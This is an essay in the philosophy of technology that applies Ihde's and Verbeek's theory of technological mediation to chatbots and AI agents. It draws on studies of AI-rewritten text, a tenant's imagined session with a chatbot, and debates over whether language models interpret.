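# Technological mediation and generative AI: how a technology shapes the way people see and use it

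## What technological mediation means

Technological mediation is the way a technology in use shapes how people perceive, interpret and act in the world. Two philosophers of technology did most to develop the idea. Don Ihde (1934–2024), an American, began in the 1970s with scientific instruments, and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who is Dutch, later extended Ihde's work to action and morality. Their examples are mostly devices such as telescopes, thermometers and hospital scanners. Generative AI systems learn from large collections of data to produce text, images or code on request. They are a harder case because they mainly produce language, which people also use to work out what they think and to show others who they are.

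### A message to a friend

Suppose a man has to tell an old friend that he will not attend her wedding. He types a draft that is short, clumsy and full of "I", pastes it into a chatbot (a program that answers typed requests in fluent prose) and asks for something kinder. He gets a new version in seconds, changes one word and sends it. How did the software affect the message, the man and the friendship?

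The message has probably changed in ways he did not ask for. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to three leading models and asked each model to improve or simply rewrite them. When the models were asked to improve the stories, contractions fell by 31 per cent on average and first-person pronouns by 9 per cent, while one measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53 per cent. "Because" and similar words became rarer, and abstract nouns and phrases such as "looking back" became more common. Narrators who had sounded caught up in events now sounded as if they had got over them. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the changes by only 32 per cent, and most were still in the same direction.

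The evidence on whether rewriting also changes meaning is less settled. Van Nuenen used a computer measure of similarity in content and found that the rewritten stories scored 0.84 to 0.90 when compared with the originals, while random pairs of texts scored 0.22. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, between models' edits of 86 student essays about self-driving cars and the students' own revisions. The models changed the essays much more than the students had, and all in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and the "grammar" edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The two results are compatible, because a text can keep its subject and nearly all its content but still lose its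 point. In an apology, the point may depend on one clause.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Those who let it write much of the text found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people without a chatbot found theirs, yet they were about as satisfied. The share of essays that took no side was also 69 per cent higher in this group. People who used the chatbot only for information or advice rated their essays much as the control group did. The researchers assigned access at random but let participants decide how much to use the chatbot, so part of the gap may reflect the sort of person who chooses to have a chatbot write much of an essay.

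How a friend reacts to a message written with AI depends on whether she knows AI was used. In an experiment by Bingjie Liu and colleagues, described in Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023), participants thought that a fictional friend who had used AI had made less effort than one who wrote unaided. Help from another person did not differ significantly from help from AI, so participants seem to have objected to any outside help. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests a reason, which is that the effort of putting a feeling into words is evidence that the feeling is sincere. But most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) saw another person's use of AI as a sign of effort, and one was close to tears on learning that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. All the interviewees used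 AI for such advice themselves, which may have made them more lenient.

### Tool, force or mediator

One answer is that the chatbot did nothing of its own. Instrumentalists hold that a technology is a neutral means to ends that people choose, so credit and blame belong to the user. A Reddit user in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) said "The feelings are mine," and that the wording merely helps to get them across. This view has considerable merit, because it keeps responsibility where friends and courts usually put it, and because the man could have deleted the draft.

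The software is not neutral, because it can change more than the grammar when asked to fix the grammar, and can alter the writer's voice even when asked to keep it. An instrumentalist can reply that a tool that does more than the user asked is a bad tool, and that engineers will fix it. That is a fair reply to any single defect, but a weaker one to the finding that models from three different companies push stories in the same direction. It also does not solve the friend's problem, because even a chatbot that did exactly what its user wanted would change how much a well-written sentence reveals about its sender.

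Technological determinists hold that technology develops by a logic of its own and society adapts to it. On this view, once chatbots exist, warm words take little effort to produce and people stop trusting them. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* warns of a similar effect, a race in which everyone must sound warmer and warmer to have the same effect. The common drift across models also supports determinism. But a determinist should expect much the same effects however people use the technology. In the essay experiment, the people who asked for advice had different results from those who handed the writing over, and the same kind of help struck some recipients as laziness and others as devotion.

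Instrumentalists and determinists both treat a person and a technology as separate things, each already fully formed, and ask which controls the other. Ihde and Verbeek start instead with the relation between a person and the world, and treat the technology as part of that relation. The man with a chatbot relates to his friend differently than a man with a pen does. He notices different faults in his draft and can produce different sentences, and she can infer different things from what he sends. He still chooses, but the software helps shape his options.

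The theory of technological mediation has to specify how a technology in use changes experience and action. Otherwise, a sceptic could fairly dismiss it as a compromise in which people and machines both matter somehow. Its account of these changes developed over several decades.

### From Heidegger to Verbeek

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave later writers on technological mediation both a starting point and something to argue against. In *Being and Time* (1927), he observed that people stop noticing a tool while they use it. Someone driving in a nail attends to the nail, and notices the hammer only when it breaks. In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) concludes from this that a tool in use connects a person to reality and helps shape what passes between them. Heidegger's later work addressed technology as a whole, which he understood as a way of revealing the world that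 turns rivers, forests and eventually people into stock for use. Because this account describes an entire era, it does little to explain how particular technologies, such as a telescope and a thermometer, differ.

Ihde kept Heidegger's analysis of the hammer but dropped his account of technology as an epoch. His book *Technics and Praxis* (1979) examines small instruments such as the dentist's probe. *More than a tool* (Vacura, 2025) recounts that the dentist feels the tooth at the tip of the probe, not the steel against the palm. Ihde therefore wrote the relation as human–instrument–world, whereas unaided touch would be human–world. *Technology and the transformation of experience* (1979), a chapter of *Technics and Praxis*, argues that any use of technology is "non-neutral", meaning that it changes the type of experience, not that technology is good or bad. Another chapter, *A phenomenology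 of instrumentation* (1979), raises the question of whether instruments incline an inquiry in some directions and away from others once scientists work through them.

The school's name, "postphenomenology", came later; *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* (Ritter, 2024) dates Ihde's use of it to 1993. Phenomenology, which Edmund Husserl founded early in the twentieth century, is the study of experience as people live it, and Ihde wanted some distance from it. In *Postphenomenology*, Ihde (2003) complained that Husserl and his heirs kept talking of "consciousness" and "the subject", words that suggest a mind in a box looking at pictures of an outside world. He replaced the subject with the acting body, and took from the American pragmatist John Dewey the view that philosophy is a tool for concrete problems. He wanted philosophers to work in research and development, where they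 could still affect a design, and compared ethicists who come in afterwards to an ambulance corps on a battlefield. In *Husserl's Galileo needed a telescope!*, Ihde (2011) later argued that Husserl saw a gulf between science and everyday life because he dwelt on Galileo's mathematics and neglected his instruments.

Ihde focused on perception. To cover action, Verbeek drew on Bruno Latour and Madeleine Akrich, who compared an artefact to the script of a play. A speed bump prescribes slowing down, and a plastic cup prescribes throwing it away. Verbeek argued that if things steer conduct in this way, they give "material answers" to the question of how to act, and engineers are doing ethics whether they mean to or not.

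### How mediation works

Verbeek defines technological mediation as the role of technology in human experience (how the world is present to people) and in human action (how people are present in their world). Technology changes both, and each change has a regular structure.

Technologies shape perception by amplifying some aspects of the world and reducing others. An infrared image of a tree loses most of what the naked eye sees but shows whether the tree is healthy. Technologies also shape action by inviting some behaviors and inhibiting others. In Verbeek's example, a person who buys a microwave oven to cook quickly ends up regularly eating instant meals alone. The rewritten stories closely fit the perceptual pattern, since a reader gets more composure and a wider vocabulary but less of the narrator's immediacy and reasons. By analogy, a chatbot plausibly invites a long, careful letter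 about the wedding and inhibits an awkward phone call.

Often there is no original for a reduction to damage. The man's draft is an original, so anyone can compare the two versions. But Verbeek (2008) points out in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* that radio telescopes detect radiation no eye can see, so the mediated perception is the only one. Someone who asks a chatbot for an apology without having drafted one is closer to the astronomer than to the man.

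The more ambitious part of the theory is co-constitution, the idea that person and world take shape together in the relation. Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, as the Dutch health service offered it in 2008. The screen shows an eleven-week fetus at about the size of a newborn and alone, as though separate from the mother's body. A scan can also reveal the sex, so parents may start using a name. All this makes the fetus appear as a person. The scan also measures the thickness of the neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome, so the fetus appears as a possible patient too.

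The scan also turns the parents into people who must decide about further tests and perhaps about abortion. Once the scan is routine, even refusing it is a decision. A vivid image strengthens attachment and may discourage abortion, while the detection of a defect may encourage it. A follow-up test that gives certainty carried a miscarriage risk of about 1 in 250. Many parents accepted that risk, though few had seen the first scan as a step towards such a choice.

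Scholars disagree about how literally to take these claims. *Rewriting the Constitution*, a critique of the school, traces how the word "constitution" changes meaning between Husserl's work and that of Ihde and Verbeek. On a modest reading, co-constitution means that the scan changes how parents see the fetus and themselves, and what they have to answer for. The ultrasound case supports this reading well. A stronger reading holds that neither subject nor object exists before the relation. The case cannot show this, because the couple had views about parenthood, and the fetus had a heartbeat, before the scan. The modest reading is enough to make the theory worth testing on chatbots.

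Ritter objects that postphenomenologists never define technology, so they have no principled way to choose which devices to study. Ritter also argues that by focusing on devices in use, they may miss effects that extend beyond that use. For example, the telescope changed how people experience the world in general, including people who have never looked through one.

### Language models, chatbots and agents

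A large language model is a program that produces text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text. The model predicts the next piece, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the next prediction a little better. Further training on examples of good answers, ratings of answers, and problems with checkable solutions gives the model its skills and characteristic manner. To reply, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again, which is why the same request can bring different answers. A chatbot is such a model behind a conversation window, usually with standing instructions from the company that the user does not see. An AI agent is a model with access to tools such as a web browser, file system or email account. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses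 the next step until it finishes the task or someone stops it. As of late 2026, the same model often serves in both roles. The chatbot that drafts the message about the wedding could, as an agent, also send the message and answer the friend's reply. Over a billion people use language models, according to Abdulhai and colleagues, most often for help with writing.

Vacura argues that generative AI systems break with all earlier tools because they are partly autonomous, opaque and unpredictable. Their unpredictability is less of a problem for a theory of amplification and reduction than it seems, because their effects are regular across many texts. An infrared camera loses the same features of every tree, whereas a chatbot's next sentence is hard to predict. But when van Nuenen varied the setting that controls randomness, individual rewrites varied more while the overall pattern of change hardly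 changed. A single user is unlikely to notice this pattern because they see only one reply at a time.

### Two claims about technology and perception

According to mediation theory, a technology shapes what people perceive and do when they use it. Sociologists of technology have separately argued that the way journalists, companies and politicians describe a new technology (its frame) affects how people use it and how it develops, perhaps even which design becomes standard (closure).

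The two claims need different evidence. Researchers can test the claim about use by comparing people or texts with and without the device. To support the claim about talk, they have to show that a description came before a design, a law or a habit and helped bring it about. Either claim could hold without the other. An instrument that only a few specialists have heard of can transform what those specialists see. Human reproductive cloning had almost no users when many countries banned it after a fierce public argument.

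With chatbots the two are easy to confuse. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* cites a Guardian feature about people who felt deceived when they learned that AI had helped write a match's messages on a dating app. The reporter called this "chatfishing". If a reader of that article learns that a friend used AI to write to her, she has a name for it before she has decided what she thinks of it. The experiments on friendship raise the same difficulty, because the participants were reacting to the news that AI had helped. Ohio State University advises that using AI for such a message is a bad idea, at least if the friend finds out. The software changes the words she reads and her impression of the sender even if she never finds out, but if she does, her reaction also depends on what she has heard other people say about such help.

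## How a chatbot stands between its user and the world

Ihde distinguished four typical positions that a technology can take between a person and the world, and called them human–technology relations. They are positions within what phenomenologists call intentionality, the way experience and action are directed towards something. People always see, fear, want or reach for something. Ihde wrote each relation as a short formula, in which an arrow shows where the person's attention goes, brackets enclose what the person experiences as a unit, and a slash joins things that have merged.

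### Ihde's four relations and Verbeek's additions

In an embodiment relation, the technology acts as part of the person using it. Someone who wears glasses looks through them at the street and forgets the lenses, so the formula is (human–technology) → world. The glasses still change what the wearer sees by sharpening and framing it. Ihde thought that users of such devices want the extra power without the changes that come with it, which is impossible.

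A thermometer outside the window works differently. A person indoors reads minus five and knows that it is cold out, though she feels warm. The technology is on the side of the world, and she has to know how to read it. Ihde named this the hermeneutic relation, after the study of interpretation: human → (technology–world). A stuck thermometer can therefore mislead her, since a wrong number looks just like a right one.

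In an alterity relation (from the Latin *alter*, "other"), the person deals with the technology itself, and the world recedes into the background: human → technology (world). Ihde used the term quasi-others for things such as a toy robot, a spinning top and a sports car, which seem to have a little life of their own. The term describes the person's impression and doesn't require the object to be aware of anyone.

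Heating is an example of a background relation, written human (technology/world). People in the room dress and sit differently because of it, but nobody pays attention to it, and they usually notice it when it stops.

Verbeek extended this scheme at both ends. A pacemaker or a cochlear implant, both examples from a FutureLearn course page, is closer to its user than glasses are because it merges with the body. The formula for this fusion (or cyborg) relation is (human/technology) → world. At the other end, the surroundings respond to the people in them, as when a hospital bed detects a fall or a care-home door opens for some residents and not for others. Verbeek calls this immersion, human ↔ technology/world. The arrow points both ways because the surroundings also detect the person. Smart glasses such as Google Glass give the wearer two relations at once, one with the street through the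 lenses and one with the text that appears on them.

In *Cyborg intentionality*, Verbeek also describes "composite intentionality", in which a device has its own way of being directed at the world, which adds to the person's. For example, a sound recorder picks up the sounds in a room differently from any ear, and a person then listens to the recording.

### Chatbots in all four positions

The first systematic attempt to place chatbots in Ihde's scheme was a 2023 book chapter by Mikael Laaksoharju, Thomas Lennerfors and two colleagues. They found that chatbots fit all four of Ihde's relations, and raised an ethical worry about each. *How to live well with AI chatbots*, by Lennerfors and Laaksoharju, summarises the results.

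As an extension of the user, a chatbot writes routine messages and arranges meetings, which raises concerns about how much initiative people want it to take. As a means of reading the world, it can identify what the sender of an email wants. A imagined example is a television debate with a live "truth-o-meter", which raises the question of whether viewers would have the time and energy to second-guess it. As a quasi-other, a chatbot is an endlessly patient conversation partner that is always available, so its users might become isolated or begin to expect the same from one another. ChatGPT encourages this relation even when it denies being a person, because it uses "I" in the denial and its words appear as if someone were typing them. Chatbots also have an effect in the background, because their existence makes readers wonder whether a person wrote the text in front of them.

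Two of these placements are doubtful. Glasses count as embodied because the wearer does not have to look at them. A person who asks for a polite email has to read the text before she sends it, at least if she is careful, which is more like reading a thermometer. Dictation and the ready-made replies that some apps offer at a tap are closer to embodiment. The suspicion of texts also fits poorly with heating, which affects a room only while it runs. Readers are just as suspicious of a letter whose author has never opened a chatbot. This suspicion is an example of the effects beyond use that Ritter thinks postphenomenologists miss, since the reader need never have used a chatbot either.

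### Old hardware and a new interface

ChatGPT poses a more basic difficulty for Ihde, who used "technology" to mean something people can see, touch or handle. In an exchange with the philosopher Andreas Kaminski, he refused to count mathematics as a technology until it took material form, for instance in a computer. ChatGPT added no new hardware, but from 2022 it changed how people used the phones and laptops they already owned.

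Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025), in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*, trace the change to the interface. Programs built on the earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued a text that the user had begun, whereas ChatGPT's window looked like a messaging app. They call this kind of interface quasi-material because it inclines people towards some uses, much as a tool's shape does, although it is not a physical object. Galit Wellner, another postphenomenologist, prefers to move away from Ihde's emphasis on material things. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann keep that emphasis because they hold that all experience is bodily, and even chatting with a program requires practised finger movements.

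They add, plausibly, that decades of phone calls and text messages had prepared people for ChatGPT. Someone used to texting friends can bring the same habits to a program, including greetings and thank-yous. They call this settled pattern "machinic embodiment stability". They contrast ChatGPT with Siri and Alexa, which also talked but rarely felt like partners because they needed specific commands and often failed in frustrating ways.

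The contrast also limits their argument. If voice assistants offered conversation and still disappointed people, the interface cannot alone explain ChatGPT's success. The model behind ChatGPT could handle most of what people typed, partly because OpenAI had trained it to answer requests and not just to continue texts. People would have quickly lost interest in a chat window on top of a much weaker program.

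Their correction to the 2023 chapter still matters. The chapter treats alterity, in which a person relates to a technology as a quasi-other, as one relation among four, but in a chat window the user reaches the other three through it. A person who wants to know about the weather can look at a thermometer, open a forecast or ask ChatGPT. If she asks ChatGPT, she is reading the world and addressing a quasi-other at the same time.

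### Partner or typewriter

People differ in how far they treat a chatbot as someone they are talking to. *The Writer In-between* (Yaghoobian, 2025) draws on a 2022 study in which writers tried Wordcraft, a writing program built on a language model. Eugenia Triantafyllou felt the program needed a name and called it Rain Man, after the film. Aaron Winslow saw it as a way to write faster. The poet Diana Hamilton avoided the chatbot interface because of the "pretense" of talking to a person. Ken Liu said that attributing intentions to the program was magical thinking, but also a kind of scaffolding that writers need to work with it.

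The same software was a partner to some writers and a typewriter to others, so the relation depends partly on the user. This can be easy to miss in the 2023 chapter's list of typical uses. Hamilton's case also supports Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann, since she had to avoid the chat window to keep the program a tool. The feeling of a presence in the machine is not new. Yaghoobian recalls that the French philosopher Jacques Derrida sensed an "internal demon" in his Mac, even though it only did word processing.

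Yaghoobian goes further and, drawing on the philosophers Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Gilbert Simondon, concludes that the whole formed by the writer and the tool does the writing, rather than either one of them. This may fairly describe times when writers can't tell where their sentences came from. But it gives up the distinction between writer and tool, which researchers need if they are to compare a model's edits with a writer's own, as Abdulhai and colleagues did.

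### A tool that appears during use

*Co-Disclosing the Computer* (Rost, 2026) proposes a fifth relation. In an imagined example, a person sketches a garden on a tablet while a language model interprets the strokes and writes software to suit them. A slider appears that shows the garden from spring to autumn. She draws an oval for a pond, the oval ripples, and a note asks whether she wants a water filter. When she writes "Show to Maria", the tablet offers to share the sketch.

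All four of Ihde's relations occur in this scene. The gardener draws through the stylus and reads the slider, the note about the filter addresses her like a partner, and the simulation runs without her attention. Rost argues that none of the four covers the arrival of the slider, because in Ihde's examples the device exists before anyone uses it, while in the garden the person and the model produce it together as they go along. Rost calls this co-disclosure and writes it as human ↔ LLM ↔ computer, where LLM stands for large language model.

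Co-disclosure amplifies the user's half-formed intentions, since the gardener needs only a rough oval to get a working pond. It also reduces the user's view of what the program can do, though this is harder to notice. A menu lists a program's functions, but the gardener sees only the tools the model happens to generate and, Rost warns, may never imagine the rest.

Rost admits that the examples are speculative, though models already write and run small programs on request. But co-disclosure is a different kind of relation from the other four. Each of those places a technology between a person and a world, while the formula for co-disclosure has no world in it and describes how a tool comes into existence. Once the slider exists, the gardener reads it like any other slider. Rost could reply that the slider may be gone tomorrow, so the gardener never gets used to it enough to stop noticing it,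 as people do with glasses. That is a good reason to observe people using such software, and Rost calls for such studies. Rost also uses "co-disclosure" for both the relation and this whole way of computing, which makes it hard to tell when co-disclosure is absent.

### One session with a chatbot

Suppose a tenant wants her landlord to deal with the damp in her flat. The landlord has sent her a forty-page surveyor's report, and she has a chatbot that can also work as an agent.

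She starts by walking from room to room and dictating what she sees. Her attention is on the walls, and the phone in her hand works like the dentist's probe: (human–technology) → world. Because she can keep looking while she dictates, she records details that she would have forgotten at a desk. The text doesn't record her pointing or the disgust in her voice, so "It's worse here", which is clear in the bathroom, makes no sense on the page. When the program writes "dump" for "damp", she stops and looks at the screen, and for a few seconds her attention is on the phone itself.

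Next she uploads the report and asks for a summary. She is now reading about her own walls, a relation written as human → (technology–world). Strictly, the brackets should contain a second pair, because the summary represents a report that already represents the flat. Whether the model interprets the report or only rearranges it is a separate question. The summary emphasises the surveyor's conclusion that the damp comes from condensation, and omits most of the measurements and reservations. A thermometer always leaves out everything except temperature, and its users know this. What a summary leaves out varies with the text and the request, so she cannot learn to allow for it in the same way, although she can ask the chatbot for more detail, which she could not do with a thermometer.

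The conclusion surprises her, so she opens the report and finds that the surveyor could not get into the roof, which the summary did not mention. She tells the chatbot that it left out the most important sentence. It apologises, she presses it, and soon she is arguing with it about whether the report rules out a leak. Her relation to the chatbot now has the form human → technology (world). The argument amplifies objections, because she can try out a bad point without embarrassment and see the landlord's likely answer within seconds. But she pays less attention to the flat itself, and she is arguing with something that has nothing to lose. A neighbour with the same stain on the ceiling would have contributed a fact, and a surveyor might have refused to change their view. Her earlier relation to the report also continues, since every reply makes some claim about it, rightly or wrongly.

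Before dinner, she tells the agent to look for tribunal decisions in similar cases and to ask the landlord's office for the roof records. Then she closes the laptop. To her, the agent now works in the background like the heating, a relation written as human (technology/world). It amplifies her reach, because it can go through more tribunal decisions during a meal than she could in a week, but it reduces her awareness of the steps and her chances to change her mind along the way.

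The comparison with heating fails in one respect, though. A radiator warms the room its owner is in, but the agent acts elsewhere, on other people and in its user's name. The clerk who opens its email forms an impression of her from a tone she did not choose. Ihde's formula has no arrow for this because it covers only what she experiences, and she is eating while the agent works. Verbeek's composite intentionality comes closer, since the agent deals with the records and she later deals with what it found. But that idea fits a sound recorder better, because an agent changes things as well as taking them in.

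At nine, her phone shows a request from the agent. It has found a form that needs a signature and needs her permission to sign for her, so she is again relating to the agent as a quasi-other.

### When something goes wrong

The tenant came across two errors that afternoon. The word "dump" was obviously wrong as soon as she saw it, but she found out about the roof only because she happened to doubt the summary.

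Possati (2024), in *Mediation and Anti-Mediation*, argues that postphenomenologists have never paid enough attention to errors because they inherited Heidegger's example of the hammer. They tie mediation to a device that works, so they treat a broken one as junk outside the theory. Possati thinks breakdowns belong in the theory because they change a relation rather than simply end it. One of Possati's examples is Peter Galison's study of the space shuttle Columbia. The inquiry started from a six-inch hole in the wing and led to the way a whole institution lived with dangerous technology.

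Possati distinguishes technical errors, in which the device malfunctions, from anomalies, in which something is wrong between the device and its user even though the device may work as built. The paper opens with a conversation that fits the definition of an anomaly, re-enacted from the user's testimony. "Emma", a 25-year-old graphic designer, told the mental-health chatbot Woebot that she sometimes felt she did not want to wake up any more. Woebot asked her to think of something good that had happened recently, and later recommended deep breathing. She concluded that it did not understand her.

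In Possati's view, such failures can work like a vaccine, with a small dose protecting people against "anti-mediation". This happens when a technology becomes so dominant that it blocks the relation it was supposed to support, as when a player comes to prefer a game to real life. On this reading, Emma's disappointment freed her from the illusion that a machine could save her.

This is partly right, but Emma's case is not clearly a good outcome. By Possati's own account, she came away lonelier as well as more sceptical. Another person in her state might have concluded that nobody would help. The failure protects her only if she then turns to someone who can help. Possati does not claim that errors do nothing but protect users, but anyone who argues that errors can protect them needs to explain when they do.

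When people learn about the world through a text, an error need not cause any breakdown. A hammer's user notices when it breaks, but a language model's mistakes usually appear in the same fluent prose as its correct statements. If the summary had told the tenant what she expected, she would have carried on. The student might also have carried on after a "grammar" edit reversed the argument. A stuck thermometer also gives no sign of its error, but its owner can open the window to check the temperature.

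When a hammer breaks, its user looks at the hammer, but someone who catches a chatbot in a mistake usually tells the chatbot. The system that made the error then supplies both the correction and an explanation. Possati observes that even a quasi-other depends on people disregarding its inner workings. A bad mistake can remind the user of those workings, and a graceful apology can make the user forget them again. Rost recommends that designers treat misunderstandings as an ordinary part of conversation and provide ways to undo an interpretation, along with a history of what the system changed. The history seems more valuable, because it lets the user check what the program did without relying on the program's own account.

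### Does the scheme classify chatbots?

A useful classification puts a thing in one class rather than another and tells people something about it that they did not supply themselves. By this standard, Ihde's scheme does not classify chatbots, because a chatbot can stand in any of its four relations. The 2023 chapter places chatbots in all four, Rost found all four in the sketch of one garden, and the tenant went through all four between lunch and nine o'clock.

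Ihde's scheme works better for moments of use, which were his original subject. If the tenant read the summary as a report on her flat, she was thinking about the flat and was less likely to ask what the program had done to the text. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same flawed summary, either as a finished document or as the chatbot's side of a discussion, and counting the errors they catch. If both groups caught the same number, the distinction between reading and arguing would not matter here. The papers that apply Ihde to chatbots report no such tests and rely on conceptual argument, imagined scenes and a few users' reports. The nearest thing to evidence is the difference that Abdulhai and colleagues found between people who consulted a chatbot and people who let it write. We would expect this difference if the user's relation to the chatbot matters more than the chatbot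 itself, though self-selection may explain part of it.

The growing list of relations also raises the suspicion that the scheme can never fail, because somebody adds a relation whenever a device does not fit. Mykhailov (2025), in an *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*, writes that the classical notion of alterity is "under pressure" and that the school still lacks a systematic approach to AI. Some devices were hard to classify before AI. The category of fusion was made for implants, and cochlear implants are a standard example of it, yet *Embodying a translation technology* argues that a wearer's relation to her world "defies easy categorization".

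Some additions to Ihde's scheme are better than others, however. His relations have an order in which the technology moves away from the user's body, becoming something she reads, then something she faces, and finally part of the room around her. Fusion and immersion extend this order at its two ends, and a reader could have guessed at both from Ihde's formulas alone. That counts in the scheme's favour, even though, as Possati points out, Verbeek does not regard fusion as mediation, since nothing is left in between. Co-disclosure has no place in the order, which is a reason to treat it as a claim about how tools arise. Alterity probably needs to be divided, because a category that includes both a spinning top and a system that argues about surveyors' reports is too broad to explain much about either.

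Every formula here starts from one person's experience, so none of them fully describes what happens with agents, and adding another category for the user would not fix this. While the tenant eats, the technology acts on the world without her attention, and the clerk reading the email forms a view of her through it. A postphenomenologist can describe the clerk's side as a separate hermeneutic relation, in which the clerk reads about the tenant. The description then needs two formulas, one for each person, and an account of how they connect.

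## Whether a language model interprets what it mediates

When a thermometer outside the window shows minus five, the person indoors has to interpret that number to work out that the path may be icy. The model's summary of the surveyor's report instead gave the tenant a conclusion, that the damp came from condensation. If a friend had read all forty pages and written the same sentence, nobody would doubt that the friend had interpreted the report. Did the model interpret it too?

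Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024) argue in *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations* that a language model does interpret what it mediates. If they are right, Ihde's account of reading the world through an instrument is incomplete, because it leaves all the interpreting to the person.

### Devices with a direction of their own

Ihde had already extended hermeneutics from texts to whatever instruments make readable, such as the X-ray film a radiologist reads. He called this material hermeneutics, and in it the radiologist still does the interpreting. In 2020 Hongladarom proposed the term "machine hermeneutics" for cases in which software does some of the interpreting. The main example was facial recognition. Recognition software adds a name to the face a guard sees on camera, so it has suggested who the person is before the guard asks.

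The argument also draws on work about intentionality. In Verbeek's account of composite intentionality, a device such as a sound recorder has a direction of its own, but only a modest one, because it isn't trying to find anything out.

Mykhailov and Liberati go further and argue that technologies have a "pole of action", in addition to the poles for the person and the world in Ihde's formulas. They take the idea from Husserl's passive synthesis, the ordering of experience that happens without effort, as when we hear a series of notes as a tune. They argue that technologies likewise connect to a wider technological environment without the user doing anything. A phone that joins a network overnight might be an example. But neither the phone nor the recorder has to determine what a sentence means, so an argument for machine interpretation needs something more.

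### From a fitting reply to a hermeneutic agent

Hongladarom and van der Vaeren find it in the way a chatbot responds to its user. Reduced to its steps, their argument is:

1. To give a fitting reply, a system has to take the prompt one way rather than another.
2. The model does this itself, because nobody has settled in advance how it will take each prompt.
3. Taking a text one way rather than another, and answering accordingly, is a kind of interpretation, even in something that has no experiences.
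4. The model's interpretation goes into the reply, so model and user together determine what the reply means.

They conclude that the model is a "hermeneutic agent", which takes part in making meaning and does not merely pass it on.

Suppose the tenant types "Is it bad?" under the surveyor's report. She might be asking about her lungs, the ceiling or her chances at a tribunal, and a reply about mould and asthma fits only the first question. A thermometer gives everyone the same reading, but a model's reply depends on how it interprets her question. According to Hongladarom and van der Vaeren, a model has to deal with the prompt's language, grammar and genre. They speculate that it also infers things about the user, such as where she lives and how much education she has.

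But a vending machine also takes a coin one way rather than another when it accepts a euro and rejects a washer. If "taking" a prompt means only that the output depends systematically on the input, hardly anyone would deny that models do it. The rest of the argument may need more than that.

### Calculation and interpretation

Many critics would deny that the model interprets the prompt at all. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, trace this objection to a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to pass back correct answers, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that handling symbols correctly is not the same as understanding them.

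Some later versions of the objection depend on how well models perform. The writer Ian Bogost argued in 2022 that ChatGPT's replies were likely to be shallow because it could not comprehend words. The linguist Emily Bender attributed models' factual errors to their lack of access to what words refer to. A better model, or one connected to a camera, could undermine either argument. Such a model would not affect Searle's argument, because the man in the room already gives perfect answers.

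Hongladarom and van der Vaeren reply that a language model must be doing more than calculating probabilities, since its answers make sense to us. This does not follow, because a complete account of the calculation might explain every word of an answer and leave nothing for interpretation to explain.

But the critics also move too quickly from how a model works to what it does. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, point out that describing how ink settles on paper does not fully explain what writing is. Similarly, a pocket calculator adds by moving electric charge around. The question is whether interpreting is like adding, which anything does if it gets from the inputs to the answer in the right way, or like being sorry, which requires someone who feels sorry. Searle thought understanding was more than following rules. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren's argument depends on interpretation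 being at least partly like adding, and their case for this is the weakest part of the argument.

### A thin sense of "understand"

They concede that ChatGPT may not understand a text as people do. They settle for a "superficial semblance of meaningfulness", which they consider enough because people use the results every day, for instance to polish business emails. By the end of the paper, however, they credit the model with its own perception of reality and its own "lifeworld", a phenomenologist's word for the world as someone lives in it. A semblance that is good enough for emails cannot justify those claims. If "understand" means only producing this semblance, the model does interpret, but by that standard a vending machine nearly does too. They have not shown that the model understands anything in a richer sense.

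They reply that people often make sense of things they know only at second hand, as the two of them did in writing their paper from other researchers' publications. They also object to making human experience the standard, because animals and plants interpret their surroundings in ways that people don't share. Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024), in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, likewise find Bender's critique too centred on human beings.

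The comparison with plants and animals may help the other side, though. A plant that mistakes a warm week in January for spring may die, and a bat that misjudges an echo goes hungry. A model that misreads the tenant's question seems to have nothing of its own at stake. A defender could answer that training corrected the model after bad predictions, much as natural selection removed bats that misjudged echoes. The disagreement is then about whether a history of correction is enough, or whether the result has to matter to the interpreter. Better replies from more capable models will not settle it.

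A model's statements about itself will not settle the question either. When Hongladarom and van der Vaeren asked, ChatGPT's answer was that it had no true understanding. They discounted this answer because ChatGPT's developers had shaped how it describes itself. The same caution applies to the opposite claim. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine took a model's statement that it was sentient as a sign that it was, or nearly was.

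### The reader's share

Another objection is to the claim that the model and user make the meaning together. The French critic Roland Barthes located the unity of a text in its reader, not its author. On this view, all the interpreting happens when the tenant reads the summary. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren answer that this would make ChatGPT the same as a printed book, which does no interpretive work.

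Their answer identifies a real difference, but it doesn't count against Barthes's view, which also covers letters from people who respond to what they are asked. The objection is also weaker than it seems, because it takes the meaning away from human authors too and so gives the tenant no reason to rank the model's summary below the surveyor's own conclusion.

A reader can also interpret only what is on the page. The summary omitted the surveyor's remark about the roof, so the tenant could not interpret it until she opened the report. Cabitza and Colombo offer a better description of a language model, as a machine that automates one phase of written meaning-making, the production of fluent and suitable text. Its words carry associations and expectations from the vast archive of human writing and gain their force as people request, read, check and use them, so their meaning is neither contained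 in the model nor supplied by the reader alone.

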